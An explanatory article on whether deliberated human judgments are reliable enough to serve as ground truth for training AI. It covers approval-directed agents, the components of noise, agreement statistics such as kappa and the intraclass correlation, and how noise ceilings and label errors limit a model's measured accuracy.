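# Reliability of Deliberated Human Judgments as Ground Truth for Training AI

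## What it means to use a considered judgment as ground truth

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples that already carry an answer. Very often the answer comes from a person, who might mark a comment as abusive or harmless, or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Each recorded judgment is a label, and the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model are its ground truth. Most labels take seconds to produce. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, want models to learn from a much slower kind of label, the judgment a person reaches after extended thought, research or discussion. This is a deliberated or slow judgment, whereas a fast judgment is one the person gives within seconds, before any research.

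Using a considered judgment as ground truth assumes that careful thought about a case leads to a single answer, and it may not. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides from a 2017 workshop talk by Evans, discusses Mitt Romney's 2012 claim that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government, not just slowed its growth. An imaginary judge called Alice gives the claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds and 0% after about five days of research. To extend the example beyond the slides, suppose Alice forgets this research and spends another five days on the same claim a year later. This time she finds staffing figures before budget totals, reads "cut" as a claim about headcount, and settles on 80%. She took the same care both times. A developer who wants to train a model on Alice's considered judgment would then have two judgments and have to decide which is the correct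 label.

### Why alignment researchers want slow judgments

Much of the interest in using considered judgments as ground truth goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), where V(*a*) is how good the human operator would consider the action to be, upon reflection. The rival design is an agent that maximises a utility function over outcomes. If the designers write that function down slightly wrong, the agent competently pursues the wrong thing. An approval-directed agent can more easily avoid the worst mistakes. For example, if it considered taking the operator's brain apart to learn more about the operator's preferences, it could easily predict that the operator would disapprove. Christiano later grouped this design with related ones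 as "act-based agents", which all work from people's short-term preferences about what to do next.

How much reflection a considered judgment requires depends on what is being judged. Christiano argues that people would have to become much wiser than anyone now is to judge an entire future upon reflection, but that to judge one action they need to know only what the AI system knows. In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, using at least the evidence and thinking time that the AI had. People can carry out this more limited reflection with AI assistance and record it as training data. In practice, it is reduced to perhaps a week of interaction between people and existing AI systems, and Christiano leaves open whether a week would inform the overseer well enough.

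When people actually reflect, rather than hypothetically, the outcome is no longer fixed by definition, because a real week of reading and talking could have gone differently.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives two other reasons to use slow judgments. First, instead of giving an AI system human goals, developers could have it decide at every step as a human would, which is promising only if it imitates people's deliberate decisions. A system that made thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could have superhuman abilities while people could still follow its reasoning. Second, fast judgments can be wrong. A video site that recommends lectures by clicks and likes is optimising for fast judgments, but a lecture can look useful at first glance and turn out to be full of errors once a student has tracked down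 its sources. Evans's slides predict that a system trained on easily collected signals might at first also do well by the standard of slow judgments, but would eventually do worse by that standard.

Considered judgments are hard to collect because they take so long. Ought, the research organisation that ran this work with Evans, says on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, that a single label can take up to five hours of deliberation. The project therefore tried to use many fast judgments to help predict a few slow ones. Ought also saw it as practice for a larger scheme, in which fast models learn to predict human judgments that steadily improve as the humans get more help. If the labels in the first round are unstable, the labels in later rounds will presumably be unstable too.

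Evans and colleagues describe slow judgments, more or less in passing, as "more discerning and reliable" than fast ones. This combines two claims, that slow judgments are more often right ("discerning") and that they are more likely to come out the same when repeated ("reliable").

### Repeatable and right

Psychologists and survey researchers have long kept these apart, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, bring their apparatus to machine learning. They treat a label as a measurement. When person *i* labels case *j* on occasion *t*, the result is

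$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label of the case. The term $\beta_j$ is error caused by the case itself, for example by ambiguous wording. The term $\rho_i$ is the person's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the effect of anything specific to that occasion, such as tiredness or distraction. Chew and colleagues illustrate the last two with a fact-checking task. Two people each label, twice, the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. One answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, because only one of them has medical knowledge. This difference between them is part of $\rho_i$. For the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, one of them answers "true" and later "false", and $\sigma_{ijt}$ accounts for the change.

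Reliability is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from the cases and not from who judged, when or how. If the terms are independent,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j + \beta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j + \beta_j) + \mathrm{Var}(\rho_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\sigma_{ijt})}$$

If a case leads everyone to make the same mistake, $\beta_j$, that mistake recurs in every label, so collecting more labels of the same kind cannot separate it from the truth, $\mu_j$. Establishing validity, which is whether a judgment measures what it is meant to measure, therefore requires evidence from outside the labels.

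The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors make the same point with a rifle in their book *Noise* (2021). In the passage that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, excerpt, teams of five friends each fire one shot per person at a target. One team's shots land close together and well off the bull's-eye. A sixth shot would probably land in the same place, which makes the team wonderfully consistent and consistently wrong. A medical version comes from Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, who imagine three doctors outlining a tumour on a scan, all of whom leave out the same part of it. The book's equation for such errors is

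$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

with bias the average error and noise the variability of the errors. Perfect reliability would remove the second term and leave the first untouched.

Judgments can't all be correct if they contradict each other. Alice firmly judged Romney's claim true on one occasion and false on another, so if the claim is either true or false, one of her judgments was wrong.

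People can measure noise, unlike bias, without knowing the right answer. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that this can be done by giving the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and looking at the spread of their judgments. When he and his colleagues tried this with insurance underwriters, the executives expected a spread of about 10%, but it was about 55%. He also said that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment, so a dataset with one deliberated label per case, which is what a tight budget tends to allow, contains no information about its own reliability.

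The outside evidence used to validate a judgment is often another judgment. Evans and colleagues scored some of their participants against verdicts from Politifact, a political fact-checking site, and they acknowledge in a footnote to their report that this ground truth is itself an especially slow judgment by an expert. Evans says more bluntly in slides that some of the expert labels are wrong.

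### Four different targets

Whether Alice's 0% or her 80% is the better label depends on what the model is supposed to predict. There are at least four possible targets, and they are easy to confuse.

A developer might want Alice's next verdict, whatever she would conclude if she sat down with the claim again. Both of her earlier verdicts are then legitimate samples, and the best a model can do is give the odds. If ten sessions would produce seven verdicts of "false" and three of "true", a perfect model says 70% "false" and still misses three times in ten when it has to choose. (This is a small instance of the noise ceiling, the best expected score any predictor could reach against labels of a given reliability.)

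Or the developer might want Alice's average verdict over many sessions. With the same ten sessions, the majority answer is "false", and the three "true" verdicts count as deviations from it. One session estimates this target only roughly, and several estimate it better. Evans's slides define the target as Alice's judgment after long deliberation, even when the model is also given what Bob thinks. The notation gives each claim a single value, though, so it does not distinguish Alice's next verdict from her average one. Evans does not aim at the truth directly because the judgments of ultimate interest depend partly on preferences, which are not objectively true or false.

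A third possibility is the verdict of a group. Defining it takes more detail than is usually given about who belongs to the group, whether they talk to each other, and whether a vote, an average or a consensus fixes the result. It also requires first deciding what disagreement means. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes an objective model, in which labels are noisy readings of something shared, from a subjective one, in which each label is a valid judgment and people differ. It warns that ground truth from one population of labellers may not carry over to another. Chew and colleagues draw a similar line between a global truth and individual truths, and offer a statistical method for telling which fits a given task better. Pooling labels makes obvious sense under the objective model, but under the subjective model the pooled labels describe a population and may not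 match the judgment of anyone in it.

The last candidate is the judgment a person would reach after idealised reflection. Christiano defines this precisely in *implementing our considered judgment*. A person receives a question and has a few days to answer it by any means, including experiments and conversations with friends. The person can also consult an oracle, J, which instantly answers any other question. R[J] denotes the answers the person produces with J's help. If R[J] = J, meaning that further reflection changes none of the answers, then J is the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J can randomise its answers, but not that there is only one. Christiano doubts the quality of the result, since a four-year-old's considered judgment on political economy would have little value.

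Christiano specifies in a parenthesis that the person and the environment stay fixed, so the same two days repeat with only the question and the oracle changing. This is a valid way to define a mathematical function, but it rules out Alice's second verdict because the definition already settles which two days she gets. No real session meets that condition, so anyone who uses real labels as evidence about idealised reflection also has to assume that the choice of days makes little difference.

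The choice among these targets also determines which variation counts as error. Bob's lasting disagreement with Alice is not error in a model of Alice, but in a model of the group's verdict, the aggregation rule has to deal with it. Alice's change of mind between sessions is error if the target is her average verdict, and part of what the model should predict if the target is her next one. Kahneman defines noise as *unwanted* variability for much the same reason. An insurance company wants its underwriters to agree, but nobody wants that of all film reviewers.

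### Where the variation comes from

A repeated deliberation can differ from the original in four ways. A different person can judge the case, or the same person can judge it in a different session. Where people deliberate together, the panel can be different. The organisers can also change the format, meaning the rules about time, information, order, who takes part, whether they talk and how the verdict is decided.

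*Noise* offers a finer division for the first two. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises it in terms of professionals at work. Level noise is variation in people's average responses, as when one judge hands down harsher sentences than another across bank robberies generally. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to specific cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. As Wahid and colleagues set it out, the squares add up, with occasion noise counted inside pattern noise:

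$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

In a made-up example, three judges each deliberate alone on three proposed actions and score each one from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable).

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Judge C | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Case average | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

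Judge A is a point harsher than the overall average, and judge C is a point milder. The variance of the three judges' averages is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, which is the squared level noise. If the judges differed only in overall harshness, judge A would score each case one point below its average, giving 2, 4 and 6. She gave 3, 3 and 6, so she was a point kinder to case 1 and a point harder on case 2 than her overall harshness would imply. The same subtraction for the other judges brings the total to nine departures, six of one point and three of zero. Their average square is 6/9, or 0.67, which is the squared pattern noise. The squared level noise and squared pattern noise add up to 1.33, which equals the average variance among the judges within a case.

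The cases also differ from one another, as they should. The variance of the case averages is 2.67 out of a total variance of 4, so the reliability of a single score in this table is 0.67.

The original table doesn't show which of a judge's tendencies last and which reflect a passing mood. Suppose judge A returns a month later and scores the three cases 3, 4 and 5. Her average is still 4, so she is still harsh overall, and she is still relatively lenient on case 1. But she is no longer especially harsh on case 2 and is now especially harsh on case 3, and these two changes are occasion noise.

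These shares vary a great deal with the task. Olivier Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's actual performance, and the rest is level noise, occasion noise and raters' individual responses to particular people. This figure comes from an interview and describes reviews in ordinary firms, where the amount of deliberation is unknown.

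More deliberation does not necessarily make judgments less noisy. People combine cues when they judge, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reports earlier research in which judgments became less consistent as the number of cues grew. Someone who researches a question for days gathers many cues. This is in tension with Evans and colleagues' assumption that slow judgments are more reliable, and the only way to find out whether that assumption holds for a given task is to repeat the deliberation and compare the judgments.

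The same table can describe panels if each row stands for a panel instead of a judge. A panel effect is a shift that members of one panel share and that another panel would not show. The effect of format is harder to capture in the table. For example, a rule that gives everyone the same background reading might raise all the scores for case 2 by two points. This would raise the case average by the same amount without changing the noise, so only a comparison between formats could reveal the shift.

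### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement, which is how far different people give the same verdict on the same case, is the percentage of cases on which they match. It flatters people who mostly say the same thing. Suppose two judges each deliberate on 100 proposed actions and approve or reject each one:

| | Judge E approves | Judge E rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
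| Judge D approves | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge D rejects | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases out of 100. But each of them approves 85% of everything. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would still both approve 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the cases and both reject 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, for 74.5% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room they fill, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

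$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.22 is poor. It is low because at least one judge rejected 25 of the actions, but both rejected only five of those. If the rejections are what a safety system most needs to learn, the 80% agreement rate is close to irrelevant. If each judge had approved half the actions and the two had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.60.

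Kappa in this form needs two judges who have both seen every case. Slow judgments rarely come so neatly, because each participant has time for only a few. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of judges and with gaps in the data. It works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement one would expect if the same verdicts were shuffled at random among the cases. For the two judges above it also comes to 0.22. The user can decide how much each disagreement weighs, so that on a ten-point scale a 3 against a 4 counts for less than a 3 against a 9.

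The reliability of numerical scores is usually measured with the intraclass correlation, which estimates it directly as a share of variance. One version, for absolute agreement, counts level noise as error. For the three judges and three cases above, it gives 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 from the simple calculation because it adjusts for the tiny sample. Another version, for consistency, ignores whether a judge is uniformly harsh or mild, and gives 0.70. Consistency is enough if the scores are used only to rank cases and every judge has scored all of them. If raw scores from different judges go into one training set, absolute agreement is the safer figure, because a model trained without the judges' identities may attribute a harsh judge's low scores to the cases themselves.

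All of these numbers depend on the set of cases as much as on the people judging them. If the three case averages in the earlier example were closer together, at 4, 5 and 6, and the judges were just as noisy as before, the variance between cases would fall from 2.67 to 0.67 and the reliability of a single score would drop from 0.67 to 0.33. A dataset that mixes easy and hard cases will therefore look more reliable than one made up only of hard cases, which are presumably the ones that justified the expense of deliberation.

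Agreement between people differs from test–retest reliability, which is how consistently one person gives the same verdict on the same case at different times. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* uses agreement as a proxy for consistency of judgment, which works better when agreement is high. If people who judge independently agree closely, none of them can be changing their minds very much from day to day. If they disagree, each may hold a firm but different view, or everyone may be wavering, and telling these apart requires the same people to judge the same cases twice.

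## How disagreement among labels limits measured accuracy

Even a perfect model of a person's judgment would sometimes mispredict their next verdict, because people don't always judge the same case the same way. This variation limits the accuracy a model can reach. Developers who don't know that limit, called the noise ceiling, can't tell whether a model that scores 75% has a lot left to learn or almost nothing.

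### The ceiling for numerical ratings

Suppose several people independently rate each case, for example by scoring a proposed action from 0 to 10. The equation of Chew and colleagues can then be shortened, so that rater *i*'s rating of case *j* is

$$X_{ij} = T_j + E_{ij}$$

The true score $T_j = \mu_j + \beta_j$ is the average rating that a very large number of such raters would give. The error $E_{ij} = \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$ has a mean of zero and is unrelated to the true score and to the errors in other ratings. The reliability *r* of a single rating is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(T)/(\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E))$.

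A perfect predictor would output $T_j$ for every case. Because the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between $T$ and $X$ is simply $\mathrm{Var}(T)$, so the predictor's correlation with one person's ratings is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(T, X) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

Two people's ratings also have a covariance of $\mathrm{Var}(T)$, but both sets contain error, so the correlation between them is $r$. If $r$ is 0.40, a perfect predictor correlates with either person's ratings at 0.63.

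Averaging the ratings of *k* people divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the average is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters as $R = kr/(1 + (k-1)r)$, where $r$ is the average correlation between two raters. A perfect predictor of the underlying score correlates with the average rating at $\sqrt{R}$. For five raters and $r = 0.40$, $R$ is 2/2.6, or 0.77, so the ceiling on the predictor's expected correlation is 0.88.

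| Raters per case | Reliability of their average | Ceiling on the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The first few extra raters help most, which is convenient when each rating takes days of work.

Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, asked 921 people to rate how strongly various properties apply to various words. For words without context, the reliability was 0.40 for a single rating and 0.84 for the average of eight, which happen to be the values in the table. Their system's scores, averaged from four language models, correlated with the human averages at 0.73, which is 80% of the ceiling of 0.92.

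A system can score far below the ceiling set by disagreement among raters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates from street images how safe a place feels to pedestrians. They then gathered 3,669 ratings of 494 images, or about 7.4 per image. Disagreement among the raters limited the achievable correlation to 0.737, which implies that a single rating had a reliability of about 0.14. The system's correlation with the ratings was 0.262, only about 35% of that ceiling.

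Noisy predictions lower the expected score further. The general rule, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to repeated tests of language models, is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho \sqrt{r_a r_b}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of true scores, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements. Psychologists call this attenuation. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, use the rule for models that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points and took the average correlation between the ten sets of predictions as the model's own reliability. If that figure were 0.81, the ceiling of 0.88 against five raters would fall to 0.79. Averaging the predictions of all ten copies would remove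 most of this penalty, so the lower figure applies only to a single copy.

### The ceiling for yes/no verdicts

Suppose people deliberate independently on 100 proposed actions and approve or reject each one. For 50 of them, every deliberation would end in the same verdict. For the other 50, each deliberation has a 70% chance of ending in the more common verdict.

Two deliberations always agree on the first 50 actions. On the 50 contested actions, both return the common verdict 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and the rarer one 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%. Over all 100 actions, they agree on 79%.

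The best predictor always gives the common verdict. Against a single deliberation, it is right about all of the first 50 actions and 70% of the contested ones, for a score of 85%. If each label is instead the majority verdict of five independent deliberations, the common verdict wins on a contested action whenever at least three of the five return it. The probability of that is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

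The best predictor's score against the majority is therefore about 92%.

| Comparison | Settled actions | Contested actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deliberation with another | 100% | 58% | 79% |
| Best predictor with one deliberation | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| New deliberation with a majority of five | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Best predictor with a majority of five | 100% | 84% | 92% |

These calculations hold only if the deliberations are independent. People who confer before they vote can share errors, so five members of one panel provide less evidence than five separate judges.

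### Why a model can beat the agreement between people

In both examples, the best predictor matches a person more closely than another person does, with a correlation of 0.63 instead of 0.40 and an accuracy of 85% instead of 79%, because the second person adds errors of their own. On a contested action, a person chooses the less common label three times in ten, whereas the model can always choose the more common one.

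Researchers in natural language processing have often treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit on a model's score. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposes a weaker version as its main hypothesis, that agreement approximates an upper bound. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to trace the idea's origin. They found six papers that stated it outright, but none cited a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. They then found 20 systems, described in another six papers, that had scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Agreement was easy to beat in some cases, such as a system that looked for lies in trial testimony, which people can do only slightly better than chance.

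Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, studied the question with simulations. In the first, two artificial annotators sorted cases into two classes. Each case had a single number *x*, and both annotators put it in the positive class with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, so their labels were least predictable when *x* was near zero. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training cases and all of 100 test cases, and a logistic regression learned from the training labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average agreement with the annotators was 0.67 on the F1 score, which measures how well two sets of positive labels match, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.58. The gap was wider when measured by kappa, at about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. Since the two annotators followed identical rules,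 they could just as well have been one person who labelled the test cases twice, so a person's consistency with themselves isn't a ceiling on a model's measured performance either.

In the second, harder set of simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, varied their consistency, and let them use a second number that the model did not have. They also tested models that picked answers at random according to their estimated probabilities. The model still outperformed the annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds widened its lead because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. It also outperformed them in a combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, in which the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, differed slightly in their thresholds and used some information that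 the model lacked.

Most of the model's losses came when the hidden number mattered most. Missing information matters a great deal for slow judgments, because someone who researches a political claim for five days will have read budget tables and old speeches that aren't available to a model given only the text of the claim. Such a model could easily do worse than a second researcher, even though its theoretical maximum accuracy is higher than the agreement between researchers.

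A model's measured accuracy can also exceed human agreement because the labels are biased towards the output of earlier programs. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) had people annotate 300 sentences from scratch, because annotators who start from a program's output can be biased towards it. On parts of speech, the people agreed with each other less often than existing programs agreed with the standard labels. Such programs had scored over 97% on those labels for more than a decade. The programs may have been more consistent than people, or the standard labels may have been biased towards the output of earlier programs.

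Some recent work still assumes that agreement between experts is the ceiling on a model's measured accuracy. *SelvaMask* (2026), which outlines individual trees in images of tropical forest, reports a model that often exceeds the agreement between pairs of experts and concludes that it has reached the "human-consensus ceiling". If that agreement were the ceiling, the model could have exceeded it only by luck. The remaining errors may well be matters of interpretation, as the paper suggests, but comparing the model with pairs of experts can't establish that.

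For yes/no verdicts, the agreement rate does put limits on the ceiling. If two independent verdicts agree at a rate *a*, the best possible accuracy against one verdict lies between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If two verdicts on the same case agree 79% of the time, the highest accuracy a predictor can reach against a single verdict is between 79% and 88%. This ceiling is 79% if 58 cases in 100 are unanimous and the other 42 are toss-ups, because no predictor can do better than chance on a toss-up. It is 88% if every case gets its usual verdict 88% of the time. When accuracy is measured against the majority of five verdicts, the ceilings in these two situations are 79% and 99%. To find where the ceiling lies, researchers need several verdicts on each of many cases to see how the disagreement is spread among them.

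*TripScore* (2025), a project on AI travel planning, assumes that people are equally likely to err on every case. With three possible labels, two people who each give the correct one with probability *q* will agree at a rate of $q^2 + (1-q)^2/2$. The observed agreement was 71.7%, so *q* is about 0.84. A model that always knew the correct label would therefore agree with a person about 84% of the time, which is the ceiling on its measured accuracy. The tested model agreed with people 60.3% of the time. That is 84% of the rate at which people agreed with each other, but only 72% of the ceiling.

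### Predicting how verdicts divide

A model that gives the odds of each verdict, such as a 70% chance of approval, needs a different kind of score. Accuracy is a poor way to judge such a forecast, since it looks only at which verdict the model thinks more likely. The log score, in contrast, charges the model $-\log_2 q$ when it gave probability *q* to the verdict that actually occurred. If the true probability of approval is *p* and the model's forecast is *q*, its expected loss is

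$$-p\log_2 q - (1-p)\log_2(1-q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the verdict, which measures how unpredictable it is. It is zero when every deliberation agrees and one bit when the two verdicts are equally likely. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from a wrong forecast, which is zero only when $q = p$. No model can get its expected loss below the entropy, so entropy is a floor on loss in the same way that the ceiling is a limit on accuracy.

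In the example with 50 settled and 50 contested actions, the entropy is 0 for a settled action and 0.88 bits for a contested one. Three models that all have the same accuracy of 85% can then have quite different losses:

| Model's probability for the common verdict | Accuracy against one verdict | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on settled actions, 70% on contested ones | 85% | 0.44 |
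| 100% on settled actions, 90% on contested ones | 85% | 0.55 |
| 85% on every action | 85% | 0.61 |

The first model has reached the floor. The second is overconfident about the contested actions. The third model's overall accuracy matches its stated confidence, but it can't distinguish contested actions from uncontested ones.

Some researchers prefer to compare a forecast directly with the observed share of verdicts. A perfect model could then score perfectly only if the observed shares came from a great many deliberations. If the true split is 70 to 30, five verdicts cannot match it exactly, and the share they produce will typically be off by about 20 percentage points.

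### Limits for individual cases

A ceiling for a whole dataset hides the difference between cases that any competent model should get right and cases that nobody could predict. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, therefore starts from a limit for each case. The cases are pieces of text, and the labels name the emotions that people see in them. If $p_i(y)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives label *y* to text *i*, any predictor's probability of error on that text is at least

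$$e_i^* = 1 - \max_y p_i(y)$$

If 60% of annotators would call a text angry, 30% sad and 10% neutral, the best guess is "angry", which is wrong 40% of the time. That 40% is the text's $e_i^*$, and the average of $e_i^*$ over all texts is the lowest possible error rate for the dataset.

Entropy gives a second limit through Fano's inequality, which for *K* possible labels is

$$H_i \le h(e_i) + e_i \log_2(K-1)$$

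where $e_i$ is the predictor's probability of error on the text and *h* is the entropy of a yes/no event with that probability. The text above has an entropy of about 1.30 bits, and the inequality then requires an error rate of at least 36%. This is weaker than the exact figure of 40%. With only two labels, the two limits are the same. Inoshita uses the exact limit for error rates and keeps the entropy one mainly because it connects error rates with the log score.

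Inoshita also gives separate limits for three kinds of test, in which the correct answer is one random annotator's label, the majority label, or the whole distribution of labels. The limit for one kind of test is a poor guide to the limits for the others, as the 85% and 92% in the yes/no example show.

### How estimates of the ceiling go wrong

These calculations use true probabilities, which researchers have to estimate from a few labels per case, and small samples make people look more unanimous than they are. Suppose each contested action in the yes/no example gets three verdicts. All three will match for 37% of these actions, which will then look settled, and the other 63% will split two to one. Treating each action's verdict shares as its true probabilities gives an average entropy of 0.58 bits for the contested actions instead of 0.88, and a ceiling of about 90% instead of 85%. With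 one verdict per action, the estimated ceiling would be 100%.

Inoshita's main dataset, GoEmotions, has about 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, simple counting puts the lowest possible error rate at 25.8%, while a method meant for small samples puts it at 39.1%. The classifier under test had an error rate of 38.8%, so whether it has much room to improve depends on which estimate is right. The estimated share of its error that is unavoidable ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the methods used to estimate the limit and to allow for careless labels. A share above 1 is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign of a faulty estimate, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The only firm conclusion is that at least about 33% of the error on this dataset is unavoidable.

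Using the same labels twice causes a different error. One common way to estimate the ceiling is to correlate each person's ratings with the group average. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains that the result is too high if the average includes that person, because the same errors then appear in both sets of numbers. If the average leaves the person out, the result is too low because a small group's average is noisy. With five raters and a single-rating reliability of 0.40, the two methods give 0.72 and 0.54, while the correct value is 0.63. With 20 raters, they give 0.66 and 0.61. Inoshita deals with the problem by dividing each text's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and the other to test the classifier.

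The two methods don't always bracket the true ceiling, though. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how such methods behave on brain recordings, where researchers face the same problem. When recordings come from people whose brains respond differently, the supposed upper estimate can also fall below the true ceiling, because researchers usually fit a separate model to each person, and that model can predict how the person differs from the group. When the noise in different recordings is related, every method mistakes the shared noise for signal and overestimates the ceiling. When people's responses differ, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range for the model's score instead of a single percentage of the ceiling.

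Suppose 40% of the variance in ratings comes from the cases, 20% from raters' lasting personal views and 40% from passing noise. Without the rater's identity, a model's predictions can have a correlation of at most √0.40, or 0.63, with one person's ratings. A model given the rater's identity can also learn that person's lasting views, which raises the ceiling to √0.60, or 0.77. The blog post *Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022) describes experiments in which models did better once they received each annotator's identity. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates lasting views from noise by estimating each person's consistency, and adjusts models' scores accordingly.

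Researchers also sometimes compute a ceiling correctly but compare it with the wrong score. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can rate the quality of scientific figures, an AI agent came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities. The comparison doesn't show that the agent is superhuman, because an average is much easier to match than another person's rating. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) avoids this confusion by reporting two benchmarks. One is how well a typical person's ratings correlate with the average of everyone else's, and the other is the best correlation any model could reach with the human average.

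A simpler mistake is to use the reliability *R* as the ceiling on a model's correlation with the labels. *R* is the largest share of variance a model can explain, but the largest correlation is $\sqrt{R}$, which is higher. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) divides the people who rated images into two random halves, correlates the halves' average ratings and treats the result as the highest correlation any model can achieve. For arousal ratings of one image set, this gives a ceiling of 0.69, and taking the square root raises it to 0.83. The 0.69 also understates the reliability of the full group's average, because each half contains only half of the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula raises that reliability to 0.82 and the ceiling to 0.90. The paper finds that its best model reached only 56% to 68% of the ceiling for arousal, and with the corrected ceiling these percentages would be lower.

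A ceiling is an expected score, so a perfect predictor can sometimes score above it. On 100 actions like those in the yes/no example, where the ceiling is 85%, it would score 89% or more about one time in seven. Test sets of slow judgments tend to be small, so a score slightly above the ceiling could easily be due to chance.

### Noise in training labels

The ceilings above all come from noise in the labels used for testing. *TamilEOT* (2026), which trains models to detect when a speaker on the phone has finished a turn, estimates this effect directly. It has two recorded labels for each clip. A listener's spot checks suggested that labels were 99.3% accurate where the two agreed and 93.5% accurate where they didn't, or 97.1% accurate overall. A model that was always right would therefore score about 97.1%, and a model that scored much higher would have to be reproducing errors in the labels.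 (The estimate comes from 197 clips and one listener, who was wrong about three of them.)

Models learn to reproduce systematic errors in their training labels. Suppose people check two sets of factual claims and get 20% of the labels wrong in each. In the first set, their errors are random. In the second, they wrongly reject every claim whose source is in a foreign language. With enough training data from the first set, a model will learn to answer correctly 100% of the time, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of claim, but it will score only 80% against equally noisy test labels. A model trained on the second set will learn to reject claims with foreign-language sources, so it will be right 80% of the time but score 100% if the same people label the test set.

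The measured scores therefore put the two models in the wrong order. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy. This bound is reasonable for the first model but fails for the second, which shares the labellers' errors.

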